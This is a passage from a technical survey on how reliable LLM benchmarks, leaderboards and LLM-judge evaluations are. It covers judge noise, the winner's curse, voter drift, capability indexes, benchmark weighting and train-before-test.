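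The reliability figures must also come from the same models as the comparison, because reliability is lower when models score close together (range restriction), and they must include every source of noise. Running a judge twice on the same prompts doesn't measure how much scores vary with the choice of prompts. With only ten models, the estimates are so rough that a corrected correlation can exceed 1.

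The formula can also show that noise is not the explanation, as in a case from *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026). Three experts and five crowd workers rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. For coherence, the experts' average rating had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowd's 0.83. An LLM judge with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.57 with the experts and 0.03 with the crowd.

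Correcting the first figure for noise in the experts' ratings gives 0.64. If the judge had agreed with the crowd equally well, noise in the crowd's ratings would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.58. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with a correlation of 0.04, so the judge did not cause the difference.

Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on which system wrote the summary. Across the four qualities rated, the share was 18% to 34% for the experts but only about 1% for the crowd workers, as expected by chance. The crowd workers agreed with one another about individual summaries, but their ratings could not rank the systems. The cause of the split is unknown, though unlike the crowd workers, the experts saw one another's first scores before rating again.

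### The same judge, ten times

Many developers try to remove randomness from an LLM judge by fixing its version and setting its temperature, which controls random variation, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether this works. Four judges evaluated stored answers from ten models on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench ten times each, though one judge did not finish AlpacaEval. The answers never changed, so any change in a verdict came from the judge or the servers running it.

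The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict in about 5% of comparisons from one run to another. Most verdicts never changed, and the changes were concentrated in about one in eight comparisons. Over hundreds of prompts, they largely cancelled out. Every judge kept the same model in first place in all ten runs, and Gemini also kept the same top three and top five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs compared.

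Ayyagari then used a bootstrap to check how many of the nine pairs of adjacent models in each ranking the data could reliably order. A pair counted as unresolved if its order held in fewer than 95% of the bootstrap samples. The table shows the results for Arena-Hard.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed between runs | Unresolved, from prompts alone | Unresolved, from the judge alone | Unresolved, from both |
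|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

On AlpacaEval, which has more prompts, two to four pairs were unresolved. Nearly all of these unresolved pairs are due to the choice of prompts. Haiku's verdicts almost never changed between runs, but it left as many neighbours unresolved as any other judge. Running a judge repeatedly on the same 500 prompts therefore can't settle most of these positions. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how close these ten models are to each other.

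The study also checked 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Not all four of the orderings that failed under other judges show a real disagreement. One failed in only a single run, by Sonnet 4.5. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 against Opus 4.1, Haiku's runs split five to five and each Sonnet judge's runs split four to six, so the models were nearly tied.

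The other two disagreements were consistent. Haiku never ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above the cheaper Flash-Lite, although one of two adjustments for length removed that result. All three Claude judges ranked Qwen3 235B above Gemini 2.5 Pro in every run, while Gemini always ranked itself higher. Gemini may have favoured its own answers. A length limit also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, so the judges may instead have differed in how they treated incomplete answers. Ayyagari chose the 15 orderings, mostly from companies' product tiers and public rankings, so eight out of 15 is not an estimate of the share of published results that would hold up.

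Comparing whole rankings gives clearer evidence that judges differ by more than their own randomness. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's τ between two runs of the same judge averaged 0.96 for Gemini and 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5, but τ between the two judges was 0.64, which means they ordered about eight of the 45 pairs of models differently. Both judges read the same answers, so different prompts can't explain this, though the incomplete answers might explain part of it.

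### Error that more prompts don't remove

A standard margin of error shrinks as prompts are added, but it accounts only for variation between prompts, not between judges. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, and the average score has a standard deviation of 2 points across judges. With 100 prompts, the usual standard error is 3 points, and including variation between judges raises it to 3.6. With 10,000 prompts, the usual standard error falls to 0.3, but the one that includes judges is still 2.0. A developer would then report a margin of 0.6 points, when the margin for a result meant to hold across judges is about 4.

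In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated these parts separately for 141 answers to safety prompts, rated by three judge models. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Across this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

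Prompt wording mattered little in Messing's tests. Accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. All four kept the same answer format, which may be why they had much less effect than Parupudi's settings.

These results concern average scores, and a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the ranking. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini gave the MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10 and Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64, but that gap alone doesn't show whether the two judges ranked the models differently.

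### The winner's curse

Luck inflates the top score on a leaderboard even if each developer enters only one model, just as it inflates the score of a developer who picks the best of many private variants. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models, one that can solve 50.0% of all possible tasks and another that can solve 50.5%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the winner's score averages 51.5%, which is higher than either model's true success rate, and the worse model wins 43% of the time.

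To estimate the inflation on a real leaderboard, the team drew thousands of smaller sets of tasks and ranked the models on each. For SWE-bench Verified, each set had 268 tasks instead of 500. They recorded how far each winner's score on the small set exceeded its score on all 500, averaged the excess, and scaled the average down to match the full benchmark, which has less noise.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Estimated inflation | Models in the leading group |
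|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 points | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 points | 2 |

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was above 1 point on seven of them. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points, small enough that they could be luck. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

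As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half, chose the leader on one half and scored it again on the other. The first score was too high by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. But the method can overcorrect when the leader is far ahead. In a simulation with a 10-point lead, the true inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. The size of the leading group also depends on the coverage required for each model's range of plausible ranks. The group grew from 13 models to 29 when the team required 99% coverage instead of 80%.

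We should expect the leader by one method to do somewhat worse by a second, even if both measure the same ability, because the luck behind the winner's curse seldom repeats. In the redrawn samples for SWE-bench Verified, the two joint leaders finished first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model did so 26.4% of the time. If another method moved one of the leaders to fourth or fifth, that alone would not be evidence that the methods reward different things.

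### Close pairs matter little, except at the top

Counting inconsistent verdicts may overstate the damage they do. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that these verdicts are concentrated on close pairs, which contribute little to an overall ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two models are 10 points apart, the higher-rated one should win about 51% of their comparisons. The two results are almost equally likely, so changing one verdict hardly moves the ratings. With a 400-point gap, the expected result is ten times as likely as the upset, and a wrong verdict pulls the two ratings together.

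In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that all agreed with human choices 60% of the time but differed in which pairs they got wrong. The judges whose errors were concentrated on far-apart pairs produced much worse rankings than the others, a difference that the overall agreement figure did not show.

The team then had six small LLM judges compare 200 school texts for ease of reading and 200 student essays for quality, reading each pair in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 nano for 78%. Yet their rankings were about equally close to the human ranking (ρ = 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on far-apart pairs, but only at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. These combinations come from only six judges, and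 people wrote all the texts, so the figures may not apply to leaderboards of strong models.

The argument is reassuring for someone who wants to sort 50 models into good, middling and poor. It helps much less in choosing between the top two, which are often the closest pair on the board. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more for ranking leading models. They prefer a judge that gets far-apart pairs right and decides close ones by a poor rule, such as length, to a judge that gets close pairs right and decides far-apart ones by such a rule. For the top two, that preference reverses, because the poor rule would decide the winner every time.

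Random inconsistency between the top two models averages out slowly. Detecting a true 20-point lead four times out of five takes about 2,400 direct votes, and a 10-point lead takes about 9,400. With a 10-point lead, voters prefer the better model's answer only 51.4% of the time, so on this measure the wrong choice makes little difference, and a buyer who can't get enough votes can reasonably choose on price or speed.

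If the top two models are versions of one model, the gap between them may be larger than their ratings imply, as Bakshi and colleagues found. In one pair they picked as an illustration, yi-large-preview's rating implied that it would win 55% of decisive votes against yi-large. It won 65% of 229 such votes, and this 10-point difference is larger than the margin of error of 6 to 8 points.

### Voters became harder to please

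Noise moves results in both directions, while drift moves them steadily in one. Chen and colleagues measured drift among Arena's voters between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only models that don't change, such as dated versions and models with published weights, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. They then tracked the votes on each pair over time. Because the models were fixed, any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

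"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of all votes over the whole period, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs of models that were often compared both early and late in the period, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, rising in every pair. Individual voters whose votes spanned at least a month also chose "both are bad" more often over time, by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers chose it more often in their first votes than earlier newcomers did.

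Controlling for language, topic and difficulty hardly changed the trend, though the data did not include the prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that people came to expect more as models improved, but they can't tell whether people raised their standards or read more closely. The data end in August 2024, so the trend's current rate is unknown.

The order of the models was much steadier. From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The 95% interval for the total change in that share runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The evidence of steadiness is weaker for 2023, because the share fell by as much as 9.4 points early on, when there were few votes.

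A company that tracked how often voters rejected its model would have been misled, because 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes appeared to get significantly worse. Chen and colleagues measured each month's change on pairs of other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers can therefore correct scores from different dates by keeping some unchanged models in a test.

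Drift can also affect Bradley–Terry ratings, because a "both are bad" vote usually counts as half a win for each side. Suppose a model wins two-thirds of decisive votes against a weaker one, and decisive votes make up 70% of the total. Its overall score is 62%, a lead of 83 points. If the decisive share falls to 56% while voters' preferences stay the same, the lead shrinks to 66 points. If two equally good models each faced that opponent, one in the first period and one in the second, the earlier model would be rated 17 points higher. On Arena the periods overlap and models share many opponents, so the real effect is probably smaller.

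An LLM judge's scores drift when a developer replaces the judge with a new version. In Ayyagari's study, changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average MT-Bench score from 8.33 to 7.64, although the answers were identical. The change also reversed the order of about five of 45 pairs on Arena-Hard.

### Disagreements too large to be noise

To test whether two methods really disagree about a pair of models, researchers can put both leads on the same scale and divide the difference between them by the combined standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For example, human votes might put A ahead by 25 points with a standard error of 22, while an LLM judge puts B ahead by 15 with a standard error of 10. Because the leads favor different models, they differ by 40 points, and the combined standard error is 24. The ratio is 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could explain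 the opposite rankings.

This version assumes that the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods used the same prompts, the researchers should resample the prompts for both together. They should also correct for the number of pairs tested. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and nine or ten of those would pass the threshold by chance even if the methods never truly disagreed.

The table applies this reasoning to some of the disagreements reported so far.

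| Disagreement | Size compared with noise | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers preferred GPT-3's BBC summaries to BRIO's, and ROUGE ranked them the other way | 37-point lead among readers, standard error about 8 | No |
| Maintainers accepted fewer patches than passed the tests | 24 points, plausible range 16 to 30 | No |
| Qwen3 14B overtook Gemma 4 31B when options had digit labels | Ahead by 91 to 292 questions in all six option orders | No |
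| An LLM judge followed experts but not crowd workers | Correlation of 0.03 where noise alone would leave 0.58 | No |
| AIME scores hardly correlated with votes in RSI Arena | ρ of 0.10 from ten models | Can't tell |
| A reward model trained on choices lost its lead when workers rated answers | Final difference of 1 point, margins of about 4 | The lead may have shrunk, but a reversal is unproven |

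Even a small disagreement can be systematic if it follows a feature of the answers, such as an assertive tone. In Tripathi and colleagues' study, that tone misled judges when they chose directly between answers but hardly affected the scores they gave.

Without an experiment of that kind, researchers can split the prompts at random into two halves and compare the methods on each. A reversal that appears in only one half may well be luck. If it appears in both halves and again on new prompts, the methods are probably rewarding different things. Rerunning the judge on the original prompts is a much weaker check, because it can't show whether the reversal depends on which prompts were chosen.

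## What can a single number say about a model's capability?

Suppose a new model scores 60% on a coding benchmark where its predecessor scored 40%, and the gap is too large to be noise. The new model's developer could use those two scores to make four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The new model is better than the old one | Both models did the same tasks under the same conditions, and the order holds on other tests of the same skill |
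| It solves 60% of coding tasks | The tasks are a fair sample of coding work, and the scoring is right about which attempts succeed |
| It is 20 points better | Equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of improvement |
| It will save programmers time | Models with higher scores have saved programmers more time |

The claim that the new model ranks higher is the easiest to support, because errors that affect both models equally don't change their order. If the tests wrongly reject a quarter of each model's good patches, both scores fall but the new model still leads. Such errors do make the claimed success rate wrong, as METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' reviews showed.

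Measuring how much a model has improved requires a scale with equal steps, like a thermometer's. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 20 of medium difficulty and 40 very hard ones. A small advance that lets a model solve the medium tasks as well as the easy ones raises its score from 40% to 60%. A much larger advance that falls just short of solving the hard tasks then adds nothing. The size of a gain in score therefore depends on the mix of tasks, although the score never puts a weaker model ahead.

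### Scores that rise together

A single number can tell us something about a model's overall capability because models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Pairs from the same field, such as mathematics or coding, and pairs from different fields had similar medians of 0.68 and 0.79, although Epoch AI's two descriptions disagree about which is which. Part of the correlation comes from the wide range of models compared, since one of the tests covers models from 2019 to 2025.

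Principal component analysis is a direct way to look for a common factor. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the process on the remaining variation. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using scores from similar models, which probably makes the common factor look stronger than it is.

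The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Doing well on tests in which models act as agents raises a model's score on it, while doing well on vision and advanced mathematics lowers that score. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title.

The common factor in benchmark scores may come from one underlying ability that improves everything a model does. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look about the same in both cases. The difference matters to someone with an unusual task. If there is one ability, a high overall score is a good sign for that task too, but if developers improve each skill separately, they may not have worked on the one it needs. Researchers also disagree about the number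 of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors and the other only one.

### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a score. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models don't all take the same tests, so a plain average would favour a model that had taken only easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, instead estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together on one scale. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

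Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 145 should score 62% on the easier one and 38% on the harder one. If another model has taken only the harder test and scores 62%, its estimated capability is 155, which is 10 points higher than the first model's, even though both score 62% on the tests in question. We can compare them only because other models have taken both tests, which lets us estimate how much harder one is.

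Epoch AI fits all these values at once and gives each model a 90% interval. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. A ten-point rise also increases the expected score more on some tests than on others. Going from 140 to 150 raises it from 39% to 59% on the benchmark WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, although both tests have the same difficulty.

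Nobody chooses the weights of the 41 benchmarks, but the formula implies them. A benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to

α² × p(1 − p) / σ²,

where p is the model's expected score and σ measures how widely scores on that benchmark scatter around the curve. Influence is greatest when p is 50% and almost vanishes near 0% or 100%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. With equal scatter, ARC-AGI would therefore have about seven times as much influence on a model near their shared difficulty.

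A benchmark that measures an unusual skill fits the curve badly, so it receives a large σ and little weight. This makes sense for estimating what the tests have in common, but it hides strengths that only a few tests detect. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

### Weights that someone chose

The testing company Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives four categories a quarter each:

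| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index mixes several judging methods. Terminal-Bench runs tests that a program either passes or fails. AA-Briefcase gives each model a rating that combines a checklist with LLM judges' choices between pairs of reports. To average a rating with percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase has a published weight of 15%, so a 200-point lead on it adds 1.5 points to the index, as much as a lead of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode. If the company had divided by 1,000, leads on AA-Briefcase would count twice as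 much with the same published weight.

When models are ranked by a weighted average, a test's influence depends on how widely their scores vary on it as well as on its weight. If two tests each have half the weight, but models' scores range over 4 points on one and 40 on the other, the second test determines almost every position in the ranking.

The tests also change between versions. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with a score of 60. Version 5.0.1 includes newer tests such as FrontierCode 2.0, so the difference between scores on the two versions doesn't measure progress.

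Changing the weights can change the leader even if every score is beyond dispute. Take three models and two tests:

| Model | Coding | Writing | Coding counts 75% | Both count 50% | Coding counts 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | **72.5** | 65 | 57.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 57.5 | 65 | **72.5** |
| C | 68 | 68 | 68 | **68** | 68 |

A leads if coding gets more than 60% of the weight, B leads if it gets less than 40%, and C leads in between. If C scored 62 on both tests instead, it would never lead, because A or B always has a weighted average of at least 65. But C would still be the only model suitable for someone who needed at least 60 on both.

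A model that beats its rivals on every test ranks first however the tests are weighted in the overall score. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a strong model usually ranks above a weak one whatever the weights. But closely matched models tend to have different strengths, so the weights can decide which of them ranks first.

### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average scores across all tasks, while others use only each task's ranking of the models and sort the models by win rate.

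Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory from 1950, applies to benchmarks that use only rankings. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also meet these conditions:

- No single task always decides the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

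Win rates fail the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank three models, and then a fourth model, D, joins them:

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. No task changes its order of A, B and C when D arrives, but B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats it on only six. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives A 17 wins, which doesn't affect the order.)

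To see how much this matters in practice, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of real benchmarks. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. Sensitivity is the largest reordering that a supposedly irrelevant change can produce. For win-rate benchmarks, the change is to add weaker models. For averaged benchmarks, it is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share a of the answers stays intact, a model's score on the task becomes

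a × (original score) + (1 − a) × (score against random answers).

The last term is the same for every model, so the change amounts to multiplying the task's weight by a.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six varied tests, had a diversity of 0.82, and Zhang and Hardt could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. GLUE, whose nine tasks mostly involve classifying sentences, had a diversity of 0.16, and they could reverse 11%. Diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96 for averaged benchmarks and 0.61 for win-rate benchmarks, though these correlations may depend on the artificial benchmarks Zhang and Hardt added at both extremes.

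Part of the trade-off holds by definition, since changing the weights can't reorder models that every task ranks the same way. The figures are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most disruptive weights and let some tasks lose 99% of their weight. When no task could lose more than half its weight, they could still reverse 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model about 45 places in a ranking of 100. Those 100 models were the best of thousands, so many probably had similar scores.

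Dropping the unusual tests would stabilise a ranking, but it would cover fewer skills. The instability matters less to someone with a good reason to weight the tests a particular way, such as a company that knows how much of its work is coding.

### The same preparation for every model

Two tests may rank models differently because the models have different strengths, or because some models had more practice for one of the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practice training on the test task. For example, a model that has seen thousands of multiple-choice science questions is better prepared for new ones, even if it hasn't memorised any of the test's questions. They proposed giving every model the same practice before testing it, a method now called train-before-test.

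In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's practice questions, producing 1,464 trained models, and tested them on questions set aside.

| | Models as released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
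| Model pairs in opposite order | 24% | 12% |
| Variance captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the most unusual benchmark, a set of open questions called NQ-Open, the average τ with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

The same models appear in both columns, so the choice of models can't explain the increase, but it can help explain why agreement ended up so high. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component rises with the amount of computation used to train them. Giving every model the same practice may remove enough other differences that the ranking mostly reflects size and training. Zhang and colleagues also found that among base models, which have had no chat training, how well a model predicted ordinary text before the practice was a good guide to its rank afterwards (τ = 0.78),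 so the agreement is unlikely to be just a side effect of the extra training.

Many benchmarks have no practice questions, and the choice of substitute training data can affect a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

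The alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn the expected format. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 attempts at each question, and the training rewards those that match the most common answer among them. Across a group of open models, this raised the rank correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91.

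To test whether practising on the test questions without the answers gives models an unfair advantage, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was almost the same on both. On a medical benchmark, the initial labelled question was essential. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because giving the same answer every time always earned the reward.

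The method also changed comparisons between models and their own fine-tuned versions. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra training in reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. A small Llama model had scored 0.6% on MATH500 and its fine-tuned version 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. The fine-tuned version's score fell, perhaps because the published figures came from other teams with different settings, so practice may not explain the whole change. DeepSeek's distilled models, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept their lead after practice.

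These experiments are good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, because the researchers changed the preparation and the disagreement fell by about half. They don't separate familiarity with a format from skill at the task, since the practice teaches both. They also don't cover the leading commercial models, which outsiders often can't train, or tasks without a fixed answer.

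A ranking of models after practice helps a developer choose which one to train further. But a customer who will use a model as released needs to know how it performs without practice, even if practice could help a rival catch up.

### When several answers are right

Some disagreement would remain even if every model had the same preparation. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a task with several legitimate answers limits how stable its scores can be. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

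R* = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the prompt settles the answer, as in arithmetic, R* is 1. If the uncertainty is 10 bits beforehand and the prompt leaves four equally good answers, 2 bits remain and R* is 0.8.

Majumdar then considers a benchmark that picks one legitimate answer at random as the reference and gives credit only for an exact match. If R* is below 1, the correlation between models' scores on two independent runs must also be below 1. The proof doesn't specify how far below. As an example, suppose every prompt has four equally good answers, so even a perfect model matches the reference only a quarter of the time. With 100 prompts, each model's score has a standard error of 4.3 points. If the models' true match rates have a standard deviation of 2 points,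 the correlation between two runs is only about 0.18. With 10,000 prompts, it rises to 0.96.

The instability is therefore noise, and more prompts reduce it. Most real benchmarks, unlike Majumdar's, keep the same reference on every run. Their scores look stable but favour models that happen to write like the reference's author, as ROUGE seems to have done in Goyal and colleagues' study. Adding more prompts in the same style doesn't correct this.

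A benchmark can often avoid the problem by accepting every correct answer, as unit tests are meant to do for code. For other tasks, more context may help. For example, a request for a condolence letter has fewer good answers if it includes who died and how the writer knew them. Majumdar argues that for creative work, some of the uncertainty is a matter of taste and will always remain. He found that the leading models' scores on most writing benchmarks clustered well below the maximum, which fits his account, although strict judges could have the same effect.

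### What a score measures and what it predicts

Researchers can't observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, so they infer it from test scores. The validity of that inference is called construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. It recommends that developers define the ability, choose tasks that represent it, keep other skills from affecting the score, and analyse errors. The RSI Arena assistant that failed GPQA because of a missing last line shows how other skills can affect a score.

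One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same ability agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, failed this check when models were tested as released. Kendall's τ between them was 0.55, while their average τ with tests of common sense was 0.64. GSM8K asks for a worked answer and MathQA is multiple choice, so the format may have mattered as much as the mathematics. After equal practice, τ was 0.84 between the two benchmarks and averaged 0.72 with the common sense tests, as one would expect if both benchmarks test the same skill.

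Even a valid test of mathematics may not show which model will help an accountant. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for different professions, which weight each capability by how often it appears in the profession's work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% of its weight to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. This weighting makes the index resemble the job more closely, but it doesn't establish that models with higher scores do the job better.

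*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes making predictive validity, or how well a score predicts performance on unseen tasks, central to how researchers rank AI agents. Its evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, teams' public ranks correlated at 0.69 with their ranks on hidden tasks. On the execution track the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly lie between −0.64 and 0.45.

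Patel and colleagues suggest three tests of whether a ranking carries over to new situations. The mildest holds back some tasks at random. A harder one ranks agents on one kind of equipment, such as chillers, and checks whether the order holds on another, such as hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewrites the tasks without changing what they require, for example by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details. They also propose a ranking score that rewards a high average and subtracts points for inconsistent results, but they haven't yet chosen the weights or run the experiments.

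The proposal includes conditions for abandoning its position, which is unusual and welcome, but one of them is too favorable to that position. A correlation below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests counts as support for the view that leaderboards don't carry over to new tasks. If the scores on the old and new tasks each have a reliability of 0.8, noise alone would lower a perfect correlation to about 0.80. A fair version would correct for noise first.

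Hidden tasks are still tests, so scores on them can predict how a model will do on similar tasks without predicting whether a factory's machines will break down less often. To support a claim that a model is useful, researchers need to compare its scores with results outside the benchmark, as METR did when it asked maintainers which patches they would merge.

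## How should results that disagree be combined and reported?

An evaluator whose results disagree can merge them into one ranking or publish them side by side. Merging works well when the methods measure the same thing with some noise, because their errors partly cancel. When they measure different things, such as whether code runs and whether people enjoy an answer, the merged ranking depends on how the evaluator weights them. TrustJudge reduces contradictions among a single judge's results, but it doesn't settle what to do when several judges disagree.

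### Giving sharper judges more weight

Suppose ten LLM judges compare the same models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit pools their verdicts and treats a careful judge the same as a careless one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a weight of its own:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(a − b))),

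where a and b are the models' ratings and γₖ measures how sharply judge k separates models. If γ is 1 for every judge, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If A leads by 0.5, a judge with a γ of 3.5 should prefer A 85% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.05 only 51% of the time. Those are roughly the highest and lowest values in one panel of eight judges.

The method needs no answer key, because it fits the ratings and the weights together. A judge gets a high γ if its verdicts closely follow the ranking that best explains the panel's verdicts. A high γ shows agreement with that ranking, which may be wrong.

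The best evidence for the method comes from a test in which ten LLM judges compared 20 models on Arena conversations. The weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human-vote ranking, against 0.9699 with equal weights. The squared differences in rank add up to 6 for the weighted ranking and 40 for the equal-weight one. Both correlations are high partly because the models varied widely in ability, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. The weights also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its rating of 0.728 is hardly above Claude-v1's 0.725, and each rating has an interval more than 0.4 wide.

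The other results are less convincing. With a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference was the weighted method's own ranking from the full data. On a set of 45 models, weighting made the intervals 13.5% narrower on average. The distance between the best and worst ratings also shrank, by 17%, so the narrower intervals don't show that the ranking became more precise.

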